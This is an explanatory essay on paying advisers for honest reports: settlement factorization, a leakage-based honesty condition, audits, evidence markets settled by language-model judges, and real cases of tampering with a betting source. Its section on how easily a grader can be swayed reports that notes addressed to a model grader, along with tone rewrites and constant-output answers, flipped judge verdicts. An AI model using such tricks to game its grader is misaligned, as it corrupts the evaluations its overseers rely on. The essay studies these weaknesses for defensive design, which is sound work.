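Della Penna's remedy is settlement factorization, which splits the work of calculating what each adviser is owed into separate parts. An adviser's report may influence which plan the company chooses, but not the recorded verdict, called the label, that determines the adviser's pay.

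1. The company turns each report into a standard record of claims, forecasts and assumptions, so that persuasive wording doesn't count as evidence.
2. It chooses a plan using all the records and writes down its decision.
3. It grades the chosen provider using only evidence from outside that provider's report.
4. It explains the result from these records. The explanation can't change the payment.

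Several kinds of evidence can set the label in the third step:

- execution traces, the logs that software produces as it runs
- hidden tests, which the provider hasn't seen
- the company's acceptance of the finished work
- later audits
- judgements based on other advisers' reports
- a combination of these that the company fixes in advance.

The report still affects the label indirectly, because a bad plan is more likely to lead to a failed move. That influence is intended, so the company only needs to keep the report from changing how the grader judges what happened.

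Even with separate prompts for the decision and the grade, the provider can still influence the grade if the grader reads the report or if the report can alter the grading criteria. Fixing the criteria early also helps keep them consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that language-model judges shift their criteria depending on which answers they compare, and that writing one set of criteria per question substantially reduces this.

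Grading advisers against each other's reports is most useful when many people contribute to one decision. For example, 51 advisers might each judge, with 70% accuracy, whether an old database will work on new servers, and the company follows the majority. If everyone's pay depends on how that decision turns out, a careless adviser loses almost nothing, because one report changes the majority in only about one case in 700. If each adviser is instead paid for agreeing with the majority of the other 50, an honest report earns the payment about 70% of the time and the opposite report about 30%. Della Penna proves a general version of this result. This payment rule doesn't protect the company if advisers collude or share a mistake, or if one provider enters under several names and grades itself.

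### How much influence honest advice can survive

No real grader is perfectly isolated, so the theory sets a limit on how much influence the company can tolerate. It depends on four quantities:

- The gain from honest advice is how much more an honest report would earn than any dishonest one if the grader were isolated.
- The adviser's stake is the most it could gain outside the graded payment by steering the decision, for example by winning the contract.
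- Sensitivity is the most that a change in the label can change the payment. If success pays 1 and failure pays 0, it is 1.
- Leakage is the largest gap between the actual label's probabilities and those an isolated grader would produce. If an isolated grader would record success 60% of the time and the actual one does so 65% of the time, the leakage is 0.05.

Honesty is the adviser's best policy, provided that the other advisers are honest, whenever

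gain > stake + 2 × sensitivity × leakage.

With a gain of 0.10, a stake of 0.02 and a sensitivity of 1, leakage of 0.03 is tolerable, because the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. Leakage of 0.05 raises it to 0.12, and the guarantee fails. The limit in this example is 0.04.

Leakage can add twice its size to what an adviser gains from a dishonest report, because the grader may be too harsh on the honest report and too generous to the dishonest one. For example, suppose an adviser earns 1 for correctly predicting the grader's label. An isolated grader would record "success" half the time, but the actual grader records it 55% of the time, whatever anyone writes. Predicting success then earns 0.55 on average, and predicting failure earns 0.45. The difference of 0.10 is twice the leakage of 0.05, although the adviser hasn't influenced the grader. Leakage therefore includes ordinary bias,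 which an adviser can exploit by predicting the label the grader tends to give.

The formula covers the worst case, and the incentive to influence the label is often weaker. Under the Brier score, an adviser who raises the chance of a label from 50% to 55% and forecasts 55% reduces its expected loss only from 0.25 to 0.2475. An adviser may therefore remain honest even when the condition fails.

This theory comes from a single-author, unreviewed preprint that suggests experiments but reports none. Its notation is inconsistent because one definition of the gain already subtracts the stake and the main formula subtracts it again, which makes the condition stricter than necessary. The version above subtracts it once. The theory also assumes that honest advice would be profitable under an isolated grader. If the company sees the results of only one plan, it still needs a method such as random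 choice or competing forecasters to make honest advice profitable.

### What higher payments can fix

Suppose the contract is so valuable that the adviser's stake is 0.20. The company could try to outweigh that stake by multiplying all the graded payments by ten. Honesty is guaranteed only if the last column of the table exceeds 0.20.

| Leakage | Payments | Gain from honesty | 2 × sensitivity × leakage | Left to outweigh the stake |
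|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Original | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | Ten times higher | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.06 | Original | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 0.06 | Ten times higher | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

The higher payments outweigh the adviser's stake in the decision when leakage is 0.03, but at 0.06 they make things worse, because they raise the reward for fooling the grader more than they raise the reward for honesty. Paying more therefore can't make up for a grader that the adviser can influence too much. Even with low leakage, it fails if the stake grows with the payments, as it might for a provider hoping to win similar contracts later.

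Random audits reduce leakage. If the company uses an isolated grader on a random fifth of jobs, leakage of 0.05 falls to 0.04, so auditing slightly more than a fifth restores the guarantee in the first example. If the provider can predict or influence which jobs the company audits, it will be dishonest only on the others.

Della Penna also suggests differential privacy, a technique that adds randomness so that no single report can change the label's probabilities by much. Tests can detect leakage but, unlike differential privacy, can't prove that it is small. The randomness has to be added in the right place, because replacing half of the company's final verdicts with coin flips would halve leakage but also halve the gain from honesty for a provider paid only for success.

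### Evidence Markets

Preventing advisers from influencing the label is harder when they supply the evidence that determines it. Some questions have no future event to settle them, such as which of two language models is better at legal research. For these, *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which traders forecast the answer and submit the evidence that will decide it. In the paper's main example, a piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and it supports whichever models answer correctly. The market settles using this evidence once it has collected a set number of questions, whereas a self-resolving market settles on the last forecast.

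As in a self-resolving market, a trader earns her logarithmic score minus the previous trader's, but here the market first multiplies each score by a number that falls as good evidence accumulates. Logarithmic scores are negative, so a smaller multiplier means a smaller loss. If the market is at 50% and a trader's evidence lowers the multiplier from 10 to 9, she earns 0.69 without changing the forecast, whichever model wins. At 99%, the same evidence would earn her only 0.06 on average. Traders therefore earn the most for such evidence when the forecast is closest to 50%.

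Traders in this market can influence the outcome that determines their pay. Someone who has bet on model A could withhold questions that A gets wrong. To limit this influence, Hossain and colleagues settle the market by a lottery that favours the model with more support. At one setting, a trader who holds 10 of the 100 questions can shift either model's chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points by withholding some. But at that setting, a model that answers every question correctly has only a 73% chance of beating one that answers none correctly. The organisers can still learn which model did better by ignoring the lottery and counting correct answers.

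The proof covers traders who withhold evidence but not those who invent it. A language-model judge has to reject evidence that is false, irrelevant or repeated. Traders can submit evidence without staking money on it, but they can stake money to dispute the judge's verdict. The trader who offers the largest stake writes a counter-argument, and the same judge reconsiders. If the judge reverses its verdict, the trader gets the stake back with a small reward; otherwise the trader loses it.

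Hossain and colleagues argue that a trader has nothing to gain from a dispute unless she knows that the judge made a mistake. But this assumes that she can't talk the judge out of a correct verdict. If a reversal would be worth $5,000 to her and she would otherwise lose a $1,000 stake, a dispute is profitable on average whenever she has more than a one-in-six chance of persuading the judge. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure.

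### How easily a grader can be swayed

Notes inserted in a text can change the verdict of a language model grading it. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), researchers told every grader to ignore claims about grading, then added notes addressed to the grader. One type of note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model.

If such a note worked equally often on a grader assessing failed server moves, leakage would be about 0.77. No payment scheme could then meet Della Penna's condition, because the gain from honesty can't exceed the sensitivity, and leakage of 0.5 or more cancels out at least that much gain. To reduce leakage to the 0.04 allowed in the example, the company would have to audit about 95% of jobs. The study attributes this vulnerability to small judges in general, so a stronger grader might need far fewer audits.

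An adviser may be able to influence its grade without addressing the grader. In the same study, some judges detected deliberately inserted reasoning errors 95 to 98% of the time, but only 11 to 60% of their verdicts stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the better answer in a different emotional tone. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a simpler exploit, in which programs that gave the same output to every question won surprisingly often on some benchmarks with automatic judges.

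A judge must be open to persuasion to be useful in a dispute. Suttle and Lillis (2026) stress this about legal decision-makers in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which measures how much an advocate's quality affects a model's legal decisions. It is hard to make a judge respond to good reasons and not to pressure. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) describes a test that challenges the verdicts of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it with expressions of doubt, claims that experts disagree, or arguments for a particular answer. The test distinguishes a judge that gives up its verdict under any challenge from one that moves towards whichever answer the challenger names. Either weakness could let a trader in an evidence market win a dispute without being right.

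### Changing the record

Someone with money at stake can also influence a grade by changing the source the grader relies on. In November 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture an intersection in the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The market relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. According to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout*, a temporary edit to the map showed a Russian advance, which caused the market to resolve "yes". Trading volume exceeded $1.3 million, and some bettors reportedly earned returns of up to 33,000%.

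The institute confirmed that the edit was unauthorized and, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, removed the employee. This shows that an insider changed the source that decided the bet, but it doesn't prove that the employee had bet on the outcome. The institute placed the edit overnight into November 16, while 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* placed it on November 15, just before the bet resolved.

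In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*, the institute says it now marks the map as provisional while staff are editing it and as final when they finish. A market that waited for the final version would be harder to manipulate with a brief edit, although it would still depend on one organisation's staff. Clearer wording of the question would not have helped, because the dispute was not about its meaning.

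Someone may have tampered with a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport that Polymarket used to settle bets on Paris's daily high temperature. On the evening of April 15, 2026, the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar jump had occurred on April 6. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that one user won $14,000 after the April 6 jump and another won $20,000 after the April 15 jump. The French weather service filed a police complaint, but the cause was still unconfirmed in late April. Polymarket switched to data from another Paris airport. Using the median of three sensors would be safer, because a cheat would have to tamper with at least two of them.

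Della Penna's measure of leakage can miss this kind of interference. It compares the actual grader with an isolated one, but both would reach the same wrong verdict if they relied on the same false map or temperature reading. The company moving its servers faces this risk too, because a provider with administrator access could edit the logs that the grader reads. The company could store copies of the logs where the provider can't change them, and test from outside whether customers can log in.
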